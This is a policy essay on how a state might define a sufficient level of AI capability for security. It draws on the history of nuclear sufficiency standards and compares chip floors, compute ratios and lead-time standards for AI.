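# Defining a sufficient level of national AI capability

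## What a sufficient level means, and why AI has no unit like the warhead

A sufficient level of national AI capability is the amount of AI a state needs to protect its population from attack and coercion, excluding any it wants for other purposes. If a minister tells an official to secure enough AI to keep the country safe, the official must eventually report either that the job is done or how much of it is left. Most public talk of an AI "race" doesn't help the official judge this, because a race needs a finish line. The legal scholars Arbel and Tokson wrote in Lawfare in May 2026 that AI has no finish line comparable to the space race's flag on the Moon.

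Sufficiency means having enough capability for a stated purpose, even if others have more. Parity means rough equality with a rival on a stated measure. Superiority means having more than the rival on that measure, and supremacy is superiority without an upper limit. A security-only standard is a level that a government justifies solely by the need to protect its population from attack and coercion, not by prestige, profit or influence.

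Suppose a town council wants a fire engine to reach any house within eight minutes of a call. If four engines can do that, four is sufficient. Parity would mean matching the next town's six, and superiority would mean buying seven. A council whose standard covers only security would also refuse to buy a fifth engine for parades. The sufficient number can rise if a company builds a chemical plant on the edge of town, but not just because the next town buys a seventh engine. In national security, however, the next town may be the one setting the fires. A rival's AI then matters only to the extent that it makes the attack worse.

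### Training, running and using a model

Most of today's AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which chips process huge quantities of text, images or other data and adjust the numbers until the program predicts well. The finished program is called a model, and running it to compute an answer to a question is called inference. Compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips used for training and inference. Engineers measure the compute in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Deployment is the use of AI in a country's firms, public services and armed forces, as distinct from its invention.

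*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips working together, while running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen. But a popular model runs in many copies at once, and by 2024 most AI compute already went to running models rather than training them. So a state that trains no models may still use a great deal of AI built by others.

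### Five tests of a unit

To say how much is enough, the official needs a unit to count, and a good unit passes five tests. First, an inspector can identify a single item and tell one from two. Second, the items are comparable, since otherwise adding them up is meaningless. Third, the unit keeps its meaning over time, so that a level set this year still describes the same protection in three years. Fourth, it is relevant to the outcome the state fears. Fifth, other states can observe it, since a rival that cannot see how much a state holds will guess, and probably guess high. The comparison below applies these tests to the nuclear warhead and to the three things people most often count in AI.

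| Test | Nuclear warhead | AI chip | AI model | AI user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable | Yes on missiles, no on bombers | Yes | Poorly: copies and variants cost little | Poorly: person, account or program |
| Comparable | Roughly | After conversion to a common chip | Only on a stated task | Hardly |
| Keeps its meaning | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Bears on the outcome | Directly | At one remove | Closely, for the tasks tested | Loosely |
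| Observable | Launchers well, stored warheads badly | Large sites well, the work inside badly | Public models well, secret ones hardly | Mainly through company records |

Warheads are easier to count than AI capability, but even they have not always been counted directly. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) draws the usual contrast between nuclear systems, which were "visible, and countable", and AI, where a government looking at a rival has no missile counts to go by. New START, in force from 2011 until February 2026, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, and the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* sets out its counting rules. For missiles, inspectors counted re-entry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads on their way back through the atmosphere, each of which holds exactly one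 warhead. Each heavy bomber counted as one warhead, though it can carry 16 to 20, because both countries normally keep bomber weapons in storage and an inspector would have found none on the aircraft to count. Sixty bombers would therefore have counted as 60 warheads towards the treaty's ceiling of 1,550, but could have carried up to 1,200.

The count left out stored warheads altogether. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026 and had deployed only 4,012 of them, with the other two thirds in storage or awaiting dismantlement. Arsenals are also getting harder to observe, because the end of New START stopped the official declarations of deployed forces and Britain no longer publishes its numbers. Still, although the size of Russia's usable stockpile is a closely guarded secret, Kristensen and Korda,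 working largely from public information, put it at about 4,400, within 5 per cent of the figure of about 4,600 that the commander of US Strategic Command gave in March 2026. It is hard to think of an estimate of a rival's AI capability with an error so small.

The warhead works as a unit above all because the harm it can do stays constant. A warhead that could destroy a city in 1990 could destroy the same city now, which let nuclear planners put a number on "enough" even though warheads are not interchangeable. The United States built its new B61-13 bomb, for example, specifically for hardened and large-area military targets.

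Inspectors can identify AI chips, as they can warheads. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and track, as Sastry and colleagues stress, whereas anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, which makes it difficult to hide, though an operator could try putting it underground.

The chip is not a constant unit, because the AI capability a given number of chips can produce changes over time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Among the major developers, the smallest amount of training compute that reached a modest score (15 per cent, after correction for guessing) on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, fell fifty-fold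 in about two years. If a state had worked out in January 2023 that training such a model took 1,000 chips, then by early 2025 the state or an attacker could have trained one in the same time with 20 of the same chips.

Chips are also only indirectly linked to attack, since the same chips can plan deliveries or drone strikes. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military uses look alike, so an inspector could tell them apart only by seeing code, data and deployment patterns that no government wants to expose. Vaynman and Volpe think this problem could be temporary. Space rockets and long-range missiles also looked alike until the superpowers buried their missiles in remote silos and left the space rockets above ground. Governments could similarly run military AI on distinct hardware,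 though none has yet made that a common rule.

A model is closer to the outcome, because an attacker uses the model's abilities. But models are hopeless as a unit to count, because once somebody has the weights, another copy costs almost nothing, and a thief doesn't have to do the training. Sastry and colleagues, who compare chips with uranium, find no obvious nuclear parallel for this, since someone who steals a bomb design still has no bomb. A model's ability also isn't fixed. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how a model of modest ability becomes a powerful agent when its operator gives it tools, lasting memory and the chance to work in a loop.

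Secret models are even harder to assess. In 1949 American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by drawing air through paper filters that caught radioactive dust, and even then some senior officials in Washington did not want to believe it. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point cites this episode and argues that governments are unlikely to have a similar way to detect when a rival first runs an AI that surpasses people in every field.

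Users are the least precise unit. Someone who drafts birthday messages counts the same as a member of an air-defence crew, and a user of a 2023 chatbot had a much less capable tool than a user today. Where the service runs in foreign-owned data centres, political interference or sabotage could cut off many users in a day.

### Five races, not one

AI capability is hard to measure in a single unit because it is not a single quantity. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre's summary of their July 2025 essay in Foreign Affairs, counts at least five separate races between the United States and China. The first is to innovate, which for them means reaching an AI that could outthink the smartest humans. American firms lead this race, but the best Chinese models are only months behind. The second is to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence services. American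 agencies get new models late and buy slowly, while Beijing can require civilian firms to serve the military. The third is to put AI to work in the economy, where American companies excel in software and China leads the world in installing industrial robots. The fourth is to supply the chips, data centres and technical standards on which other countries will build. American firms favour wealthy partners, while China offers cheaper, "good enough" systems to much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which both governments should want to avoid.

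These standings are the judgements of two authors who argue for a more active American policy and measure few of the standings. Their claim that the races are separate is better supported. *Foreign Affairs* returned to it in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), which describes how an edge in one domain does not automatically become an edge in another. American firms then controlled several times as much compute as Chinese firms, but the gap between the two countries' best models was already marginal for everyday work such as translation, summaries and routine code.

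The list is useful to the official mainly because it shows what a security-only standard can leave out. Such a standard can exclude a share of the world's technical infrastructure, which is a matter of influence, and faster growth, which is a matter of prosperity. It still includes military and intelligence uses, along with any frontier capabilities an attacker could use against the country. The hard cases fall between these groups, such as a robot factory that makes cars in peacetime and drones in war.

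### How compute became the shorthand

Governments had several dimensions to choose from and settled on compute, the one they could count. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) traces how this happened. Early machine-learning researchers had put more weight on data. In 2019 the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that use more computation eventually outperform those built on human insight. Researchers at Baidu and later at OpenAI expressed this intuition mathematically as scaling laws, under which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers add data, model size and compute. In 2020 Ben Buchanan, a scholar of national security, grouped data, algorithms and compute as the "AI Triad" and argued that compute gave the United States its most durable leverage because advanced chips come from very few places.

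Governments then wrote rules based on computing power. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of high-end chips to China. A year later President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act, still in force, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. A US export framework of January 2025 applied the same approach to the worldwide distribution of chips and model weights.

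Training compute is a good guide to who can build the next frontier model. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to it. They estimate that ten times the compute raises the odds of a correct answer by a factor of about 2.2, which would take a model from 50 per cent on the exam to about 69. Across all 809 models, however, compute accounts for only 32 per cent of the variation, and even after allowing for developer and release date, some models turn compute into performance about 40 times as efficiently as others. Compute is least reliable as a guide to capability below the frontier, where most of the AI that a state has to fear or can use is found.

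It also leaves out the compute that goes into running a model. Ansari gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that makes repeated attempts or reasons at length. The second model would fall below even the European threshold. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) contains a simple correction, which is to approximate capability by a weighted sum of two logarithms:

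capability ≈ a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

If the weights a and b were equal, a hundredfold increase in inference compute would offset a hundredfold cut in training compute, but nobody has a settled value for the weights. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training that adapts an existing model to a particular task, takes even less compute, typically under 1 per cent of what the original training used, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

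Gupta and Reddie take the objection furthest, with two military examples that a count of frontier compute would miss. Ukraine's forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on devices roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is meant for training software to identify radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

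Gupta and Reddie also have a political objection. The US Commerce Department issued its framework in January 2025 and within four months, under a new president, announced that it would withdraw it, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy. In December 2025 the administration allowed sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Gupta and Reddie attribute these reversals to the lack of a working definition of the harm the limits were meant to prevent, which meant that no evidence about harm could be used to defend them. An official who defines "enough" as a number of chips, without naming the attack those chips are meant to stop, leaves that number open to the same political bargaining.

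## How nuclear planners defined sufficiency when they could count

Unlike AI policymakers, American nuclear planners in the 1960s had a definite attack to prevent and weapons they could count. They still disagreed about how much was enough, and the number they settled on depended a good deal on a budget fight.

The fight over how many missiles were enough began in June 1962, when Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, announced that in a nuclear war the United States would aim first at Soviet forces and spare the cities. This strategy set no upper limit on the American arsenal, because every new Soviet missile gave the Air Force another target and a reason to ask for more missiles. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001), the leaders of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, soon requested some 10,000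 Minuteman missiles. McNamara repeatedly asked his adviser William Kaufmann what the ceiling was.

### From a level of damage to 400 megatons

McNamara defined sufficiency as assured destruction. After absorbing a surprise attack, the United States had to be able to kill 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. The ability to retaliate after such an attack is called second-strike capability. McNamara said he chose that level of damage because it would be "intolerable punishment to any 20th century industrial nation" (quoted in Olav Njølstad, *In Search of Superiority*, 1994). This was his judgement about what Soviet leaders could bear, and nobody could test it.

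His staff then had to turn the damage into weapons. A megaton is the explosive energy of a million tons of TNT, but adding up megatons overstates what large bombs do to a city. A blast spreads in three dimensions while a city lies flat, so a bomb with eight times the energy flattens only about four times the area. Planners therefore counted in equivalent megatons:

equivalent megatons = number of warheads × (yield of each in megatons)^(2/3)

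One eight-megaton bomb counts as 4 equivalent megatons, and eight one-megaton bombs count as 8.

The planners settled on 400 equivalent megatons, largely because doubling that would have destroyed almost no more industry. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, two of McNamara's analysts, published the figures in their book *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). If 200 equivalent megatons reached their targets, they would kill about 21 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy 72 per cent of industry. With 400 the figures rose to 30 and 76 per cent, and with 800 to 39 and 77. Additional warheads do less damage because the first go to the biggest cities and later ones to smaller and smaller towns. By these figures, 200 would already have met the lower end of McNamara's requirement, so the requirement alone doesn't explain the choice of 400.

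Planners also wanted each of the three forces (bombers, land-based missiles and submarines) to be able to deliver the 400 by itself. That could triple the requirement without changing the damage it was meant to guarantee. The extra capacity was there in case one force, or even two, failed, and how much to have was again a matter of judgement.

In a 1996 interview, Kaufmann called assured destruction "a device to try to fend off the Air Force, primarily", and also a "white lie". It succeeded in holding the Air Force back. Njølstad records that the Minuteman force reached its authorised maximum of 1,000 missiles in April 1967, a tenth of what the Air Force had asked for, and that the limits McNamara set in those years lasted well into Ronald Reagan's presidency.

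The standard governed which weapons the United States bought much more than how it planned to use them. American war plans stayed essentially the same between 1962 and 1968, and in 1968 only 7 per cent of the land-based missiles were aimed at cities, industry and other civilian targets. This is somewhat encouraging for officials today, because even a partly arbitrary number can hold down spending for fifteen years if the people who set it control the budget and the unit it is measured in keeps its meaning.

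### Four criteria without a number

The Soviet Union had reached rough parity in long-range nuclear forces by the time Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the State Department's documents on the period. At a National Security Council meeting that February, his adviser Henry Kissinger went through five options, ranging from "dominance" down to "minor deterrence", which the notes describe as fashionable at MIT and Harvard. In the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of National Security Council Meeting*, David Packard, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, calls dominance "damn near impossible". American forces could not destroy the Soviet submarines, and the Soviet Union could cheaply overwhelm any missile defence. Nixon told the group to leave out the minimum option, so their policy would have to fall somewhere in the wide range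 between dominance and minor deterrence.

The council met again on 18 June, and six days later Nixon's decision went out as National Security Decision Memorandum 16. The one-page memorandum, the National Security Council's *Criteria for Strategic Sufficiency* (1969), uses four criteria to define sufficiency with respect to nuclear attacks on the United States.

The first is to keep high confidence that the country's second-strike capability can deter an all-out surprise attack on its strategic forces. This is assured destruction without the percentages, since the memorandum doesn't specify how much damage is enough to deter or how high "high confidence" is. Officials still used a number in private. In the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, which covers part of the June session, Nixon asks how anyone can talk of a Soviet first strike if the United States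 can maintain "30% a.d." (assured destruction).

The second criterion is that the Soviet Union should have no incentive to strike first in a crisis. A count of missiles can't show whether a force meets this criterion. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, each missile carries one warhead, and it takes two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo. An attacker who fires everything destroys 50 missiles and has none left, while the enemy still has 50. If each missile instead carries three warheads that can hit separate targets, the attacker can fire 67 missiles, destroy all 100 on the other side and have 33 left. Both sides start with as many missiles as before, but striking first now gives an advantage. Submarines at sea and bombers already in the air remove most of that advantage, so whether a force meets the criterion depends on how well forces can hide or escape as well as on how many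 there are.

The third is that the Soviet Union must not be able to cause significantly more deaths and industrial damage in the United States than it would itself suffer. This comparison with a rival fits badly with the ordinary meaning of "enough". If a war would kill 100 million people on each side, the United States passes. If the Soviet government then builds shelters that cut its own losses to 60 million, the United States fails, although no American is in more danger than before. It could pass again by aiming more weapons at Soviet citizens, which would protect nobody if war came. The case for the comparison is that a state that expects to lose much less in a war can more freely use the threat of war to coerce its rival. The memorandum doesn't specify how large a difference would count as significant.

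The last criterion calls for defences that limit the damage from small attacks or accidental launches to a low level. The planners gave no figures for "small" or "low" either. This is the only one of the four criteria that concerns protecting people directly, and the planners confined it to attacks they thought they could stop. Packard had told the council in February that missile defence might handle an early Chinese force but not a full-scale Soviet one. In the ABM Treaty of 1972, the United States gave up most of the defences it might have built. Packard recalled in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* thinking that missile defence might be a good thing to trade away in negotiations.

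All four criteria state what the forces must do or prevent, a form of standard that also suits AI, but none gives a quantity. The memorandum adopted them only for planning and "pending further studies". Two weeks later, the National Security Council's *U.S. Strategic Capabilities* (1969) ordered one of those studies, an evaluation of American forces projected through 1978. Kissinger had recommended the criteria to Nixon because they would give clear guidelines for the coming arms talks and for consultations with allies. Negotiators can use a statement of aims in this way even if it doesn't specify what to build.

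### "A good word to use in a speech"

Nixon publicly defined sufficiency in *The Doctrine of Strategic Sufficiency*, part of his 1971 report to Congress on foreign policy. In the narrow military sense, he wrote, it meant enough force to deter an attack by threatening damage in return. In the broader political sense, it meant enough to keep the United States and its allies from being coerced. A security-only standard for AI also has to cover both attack and coercion.

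The public doctrine also set an upper limit, which the secret memorandum did not. The Soviet Union should not be able to reasonably interpret the number, characteristics and deployment of American forces as preparation for a disarming attack. Nixon said this was why the United States had hardened its silos and started to build missile defences instead of adding missiles and bombers. A large lead would also be pointless, because the other side would spend whatever it took to restore the balance.

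This upper limit depended on what Soviet planners could reasonably infer, and American officials were poor judges of that. At the June 1969 meeting, Nixon asked Richard Helms, the Director of Central Intelligence, whether the multiple warheads the Soviet Union was testing were a first-strike weapon. "Oh, yes sir, it is," Helms answered. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, said that the Soviets couldn't read America's own multiple-warhead programme as a threat to their silos. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, valued the same programme for the extra targets it could hit, and mentioned the good accuracy of the new Minuteman. Everyone in the room might have been sincere, but a limit won't restrain much if each side applies it to its own forces based on how it sees its own intentions.

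When a questioner noted that the president had used the word "sufficiency" and asked what it meant, Packard replied that it was "a good word to use in a speech" and that, beyond that, "it doesn't mean a God-damned thing." The mathematician Serge Lang (1969), in a letter to the New York Review of Books, traced the exchange to a Washington Post dispatch that the International Herald Tribune printed on 18 June, the day the council met to discuss the criteria. In the later WGBH interview, Packard remembered saying only that he didn't really know what the expression meant.

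The word "sufficiency" did have a political use. In *Sufficiency* (Arms Control Wonk, 2013), the arms-control analyst Michael Krepon explains that Soviet negotiators would never accept a treaty based on American superiority, while sceptics at home would object if Nixon gave it up. "Sufficiency" let Nixon abandon superiority without saying "parity". Krepon adds that the standard was no obstacle to new weapons programmes.

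A year before Packard, Albert Wohlstetter, the strategist who had introduced the distinction between first-strike and second-strike forces, objected to the whole vocabulary. His comments on a draft by Carl Kaysen for the Brookings Institution were published as RAND's *Critique of a Brookings Agenda for the Nation on Military Strategy* (1968). Kaysen wanted to argue against American superiority. Wohlstetter advised him not to replace it with parity, because both notions were too vague "to give much of a shape to anything". He dismissed the matching of megatons, missiles and bombers as banal, and told Kaysen to ask what the country needed for stated objectives.

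That is close to what the four criteria tried to do a year later. Wohlstetter also saw two complications that the criteria left out. American nuclear forces protected Europe and Japan as well as the United States, so "enough" depended on who was to be protected. He also disliked dividing interests into vital ones, to be defended at any cost, and the rest. Costs and interests both vary by degrees, he wrote, and he doubted that anyone sensible would defend even New York or Boston by any means whatsoever. If he was right, a sufficient level is the point at which a government decides that a little more safety isn't worth the cost, and finding that point requires a judgment about cost as well as a study of the threat.

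### Which count showed who was ahead

Anyone comparing the two arsenals had to choose what to count. They could count launchers, which are the missiles and bombers that carry the weapons, or warheads, which are the weapons themselves. They could also add up megatonnage, the warheads' total explosive energy, or throw-weight, the total weight that the missiles can send to their targets. In an invented example, Country A has 100 missiles, each able to carry 1.5 tonnes and armed with ten 0.1-megaton warheads. Country B has 150 missiles, each able to carry 3 tonnes and armed with one 1-megaton warhead.

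| Measure | Country A | Country B | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 100 | 150 | B |
| Warheads | 1,000 | 150 | A |
| Megatonnage | 100 | 150 | B |
| Equivalent megatonnage | about 215 | 150 | A |
| Throw-weight (tonnes) | 150 | 450 | B |

Every figure in the table is exact or nearly so, but together they don't establish which country is stronger, because each measures something different. The number of warheads limits how many separate targets a country can hit, while equivalent megatonnage roughly indicates how much urban area it can destroy. Throw-weight indicates how many more warheads its missiles might carry later. Launchers matter partly because the other side can see them.

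The real arsenals diverged in much the same way. Packard told the council in February 1969 that the Soviet Union would soon have more missiles overall, while the United States led in submarine-launched missiles and had many more bombers. In June he put the Soviet lead in throw-weight at two to one. Laird thought this would make a big difference in the long run. Nixon was less interested, and said "Forget payload; enough is enough" when he asked why multiple warheads were important.

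Launcher counts also did not show the largest change of the 1970s. The United States kept to McNamara's limits on missile numbers but fitted the missiles with multiple warheads. By Njølstad's figures, its ballistic-missile warheads rose from 1,710 in 1970 to more than 7,000 ten years later, and the new ones were better at destroying hardened targets. McNamara had justified multiple warheads chiefly as a way to get through Soviet missile defences. The 1972 ABM Treaty removed most of that justification, but the programme continued.

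James Schlesinger, who became Secretary of Defense in 1973, responded to the conflicting counts with a standard he called "essential equivalence". Ted Greenwood and Michael Nacht analysed it in a Foreign Affairs article that Senator Edmund Muskie had printed in the Congressional Record (*Counterforce Strategy*, 1974). The standard allowed the two forces to differ on individual items, provided the differences did not all favour the Soviet Union, which then led in missile launchers and total megatonnage and seemed likely to overtake the United States in deliverable warheads too. Schlesinger also wanted to match the Soviet ability to destroy missiles in their silos. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* quotes him asking for "a symmetrical balancing of the strategic forces on both sides".

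An advantage of this rule for combining measures is that both sides can pass at once. In the table, A leads in two rows and B in three, so neither is behind on everything. But the rule doesn't weight the measures, so a country could trail badly in four rows, lead slightly in the fifth and still pass. A country could also fail despite being comfortably able to retaliate.

Greenwood and Nacht argued that the bombers, submarines and land-based missiles that survived even the worst attack could still inflict overwhelming damage, so a Soviet lead on paper changed little. They thought essential equivalence was largely about images, since American leaders had given up superiority but were unwilling to appear "less than coequal". They also warned that tying American weapons to Soviet ones might make Soviet leaders too confident that they could control what Washington bought.

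Schlesinger answered that Soviet leaders who believed they were ahead might try to exploit their perceived lead in a crisis, regardless of what the weapons could physically do. He later told Njølstad that his primary ambition had been "to manipulate the minds of the Soviets". Coercion works through beliefs, so a security standard can't ignore them. But any visible lead might impress somebody, so a government that counts appearances as a threat has no principled place to stop short of matching its rival on every measure people notice.

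American policy moved some way in that direction. Warner Schilling mocked the decade's vocabulary in the title of a 1981 article in International Security, which described a search for "Sufficiently Equivalent Countervailing Parity". Njølstad is harsher, regarding the official change from assured destruction to sufficiency, which Laird announced in March 1971, as only a change in terminology. He titles his conclusion "A continuous search for superiority". The growth in warheads supports him, but the limit on launchers is evidence against him, since a government seeking superiority in everything would hardly have kept it for so long. Sufficiency seems to have held only for what officials had agreed to count.

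Counting also gave planners little help in predicting future forces, because satellites could photograph silos but couldn't show whether the Soviet Union had decided to build more. *Back to the Future* (Payne and Costlow, 2023) recalls that American intelligence wrongly judged in 1963 that the Soviet Union wasn't trying to match the United States in intercontinental weapons. By 1968 it judged, wrongly again, that the Soviet Union had reached parity and would now turn to other areas of defence.

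### What carries over to AI

An AI standard can start, as Nixon's criteria did, from what the state must be able to do or prevent. It will then face Packard's objection unless it includes a threshold that the state could be seen to miss. "No more than one hospital in a hundred without power for over a day" is such a threshold, whether or not one in a hundred is the right figure, while "high confidence" and "a low level" are too vague to test. The people who write the standard should also settle how to combine the measures before they know who leads on each one, because afterwards every faction will prefer the count that suits it.

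Only part of McNamara's method works for AI. He started with a level of damage, worked out how much explosive it required, and then calculated the number of missiles and bombers. A government can similarly decide how much harm from AI it will tolerate, but it can't yet translate that into a level of capability. Planners could work out the effect of a one-megaton explosion on a city from physics and a map. Nobody has a comparable curve linking a number of chips, or a score on a test, to the damage an attacker could do. Without one, a government can't identify the point where buying more adds little, so it has no obvious place to stop.

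A ceiling on chips would also lose its meaning much sooner than the nuclear limits did. The ceiling of 1,000 missiles stood for fifteen years, even though putting multiple warheads on a single missile undermined it.

Assured destruction measured what the United States could do to an attacker, and it protected Americans only if the attacker had a known location and something to lose. A criminal group using a stolen AI model may have neither. For such attacks, the useful precedent is the criterion of limiting damage at home, which nuclear planners applied only to small attacks and then largely gave up in negotiations.

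## Choosing the form of the standard

Nixon's planners wrote their criteria as things American forces had to do or prevent. They could have defined "enough" in other ways, and the form of a standard determines what evidence an official can later offer that it has been met. A standard for AI can take four forms. A floor is a fixed minimum that does not depend on what a rival holds. A ratio standard is a multiple or fraction of the rival's holdings. A lead-time standard is the number of months a state must stay ahead of a rival, or the most months it may fall behind. A functional criterion is something the state must still be able to do, or prevent, under attack. Much of the American argument in 2026 has been about lead time, but participants rarely explain how long a lead has to be.

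### A fixed minimum

A floor might read: "The government shall at all times have the use of 50,000 chip-equivalents in data centres on national territory." Chip-equivalents count different chips in units of one reference chip, such as Nvidia's H100. To set the number, the drafter has to know which jobs the chips must do during an attack, how many chips each job takes and how many the attack might disable. Suppose guarding the country's networks takes 1,000 copies of a model running day and night, and each copy needs 30 chips, for a total of 30,000. If planners expect to lose two chips in five to sabotage and power cuts, they need 50,000 to have 30,000 left.

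An official can check whether a country meets an absolute floor without gathering intelligence on other countries. A rival's new data centre doesn't change the floor, and a small country with no hope of leading the field can still set one and reach it.

A floor of 30,000 chips quickly becomes outdated because the same result takes fewer chips each year, as Mertens and colleagues found for training. The defensive work may soon take far fewer chips than that, which would make the floor wasteful. But attackers need fewer chips too, so there may be more attackers and more defensive work. The official can't tell from the floor which effect is larger.

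A floor also gives an agency no reason to stop acquiring chips, since an agency with 500,000 complies just as well as one with 50,000. To turn a floor into a standard of sufficiency, the drafter has to add a second sentence that requires a justification other than this standard for any chips above the floor.

### A multiple of the rival's holdings

A ratio clause might read: "The country and its allies shall hold at least ten times as much AI compute as Country B." Ten is a realistic figure for the United States and China. Scott Alexander used it for the American advantage in his 2025 Astral Codex Ten post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*.

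A standard set as a ratio stays useful for longer than one set as a floor. If somebody finds a way to get twice as much out of every chip, and both countries learn of it, a floor of 50,000 chips represents twice as much capacity as before, but a ratio of ten to one still represents the same relative advantage. Alexander thinks most advances spread this way, because the other country soon learns of them or steals them.

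However, the drafter now has to know how much compute the rival holds, and chips can cross borders undetected. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, but only ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. The United States would therefore meet a ten-to-one requirement for new compute either comfortably or barely, depending on how many chips reach China through Singapore and Malaysia. Even a modest error can make it unclear whether a country meets the requirement. If Country A holds 100 units of compute and its analysts estimate that Country B holds between 8 and 12, the ratio could be anywhere from 8.3 to 12.5.

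A ratio standard can also require more of A when the danger hasn't grown. If B buys 100,000 chips for its hospitals, A has to buy a million to maintain a ten-to-one ratio, even though nobody in A is less safe. And if B can do serious harm with 20 chips, A gains little protection from having a hundred times as many.

Alexander was interested in the ratio because of a common complaint that safety rules would make America lose the race. He looked at the bills then being discussed, which would require the largest developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He estimated the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that do similar testing, at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work, which is at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion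 cost of training a GPT-6-generation model. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would bring the figure nearer to 1 per cent, and he added another 1 per cent for the next round of rules, which would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold.

He also equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the ratio, as the scaling laws suggest, his figures convert into time:

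months of lead ≈ M × log₁₀(compute ratio), with M between 12 and 24

| Change | Ratio left | Lead left (months) | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12 to 24 | none |
| Safety rules add 2% to training costs | 9.8 | 11.9 to 23.8 | 3 to 6 days |
| Safety rules add 10% | 9.1 | 11.5 to 23.0 | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Ten such rules, each adding 10% | 3.9 | 7.0 to 14.1 | 5 to 10 months |
| Large chip sales to China | 2 | 3.6 to 7.2 | 8 to 17 months |

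Alexander concedes that his estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten and that ten such burdens could accumulate, which together might decide a close race. The last row uses his estimate of the effect of allowing advanced chip exports. On these numbers, anyone who opposes safety testing for fear of China should worry far more about selling it chips.

Alexander's estimate of how much time a compute advantage is worth now looks too high. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, also sees a large American advantage in compute, but in May 2026 it described the lead in models only as "at least several months". It blames smuggled chips and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. If a tenfold compute advantage is worth only six months, the 2 per cent cost of safety rules falls to the equivalent of less than two days. Alexander's point about the rules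 would still hold, but a tenfold advantage would give much less security than it seemed to.

### Months ahead

The United States used to have a lead-time standard for some technologies, a "sliding scale" under which it had to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of competitors. President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, abandoned that approach in September 2022. He said that in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

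The old rule defined how much of a lead was enough. If a new generation of chips arrives every two years, a couple of generations is about four years, and an official can check whether the rival's best chip is at least that far behind. The new rule calls for the longest possible lead, so ten years isn't enough if eleven are possible. That is a standard of supremacy, although Sullivan was speaking about chips rather than AI as a whole. He argued that computing multiplies a country's strength in many other fields and that America faced a competitor determined to overtake it. Those are good reasons to want a longer lead than before, but not to leave its length unspecified.

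President Trump's position is just as open-ended. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), he sees AI leadership as a contest with China and wants minimal regulation so that the United States stays dominant.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) proposes tighter export controls and action against distillation, which might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities by 2028. A clause based on the lower figure might read: "Our best model of 12 months ago must have been able to do everything that Country B's best model can do today." Applying this clause requires knowing when each side first reached each capability, including in unreleased models. Measured lags also differ from test to test.

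The best security argument for a lead is that it gives defenders time. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Mythos Preview, which can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack without human help. With it, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. The company also expects that in a close race, developers would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments would hesitate to regulate.

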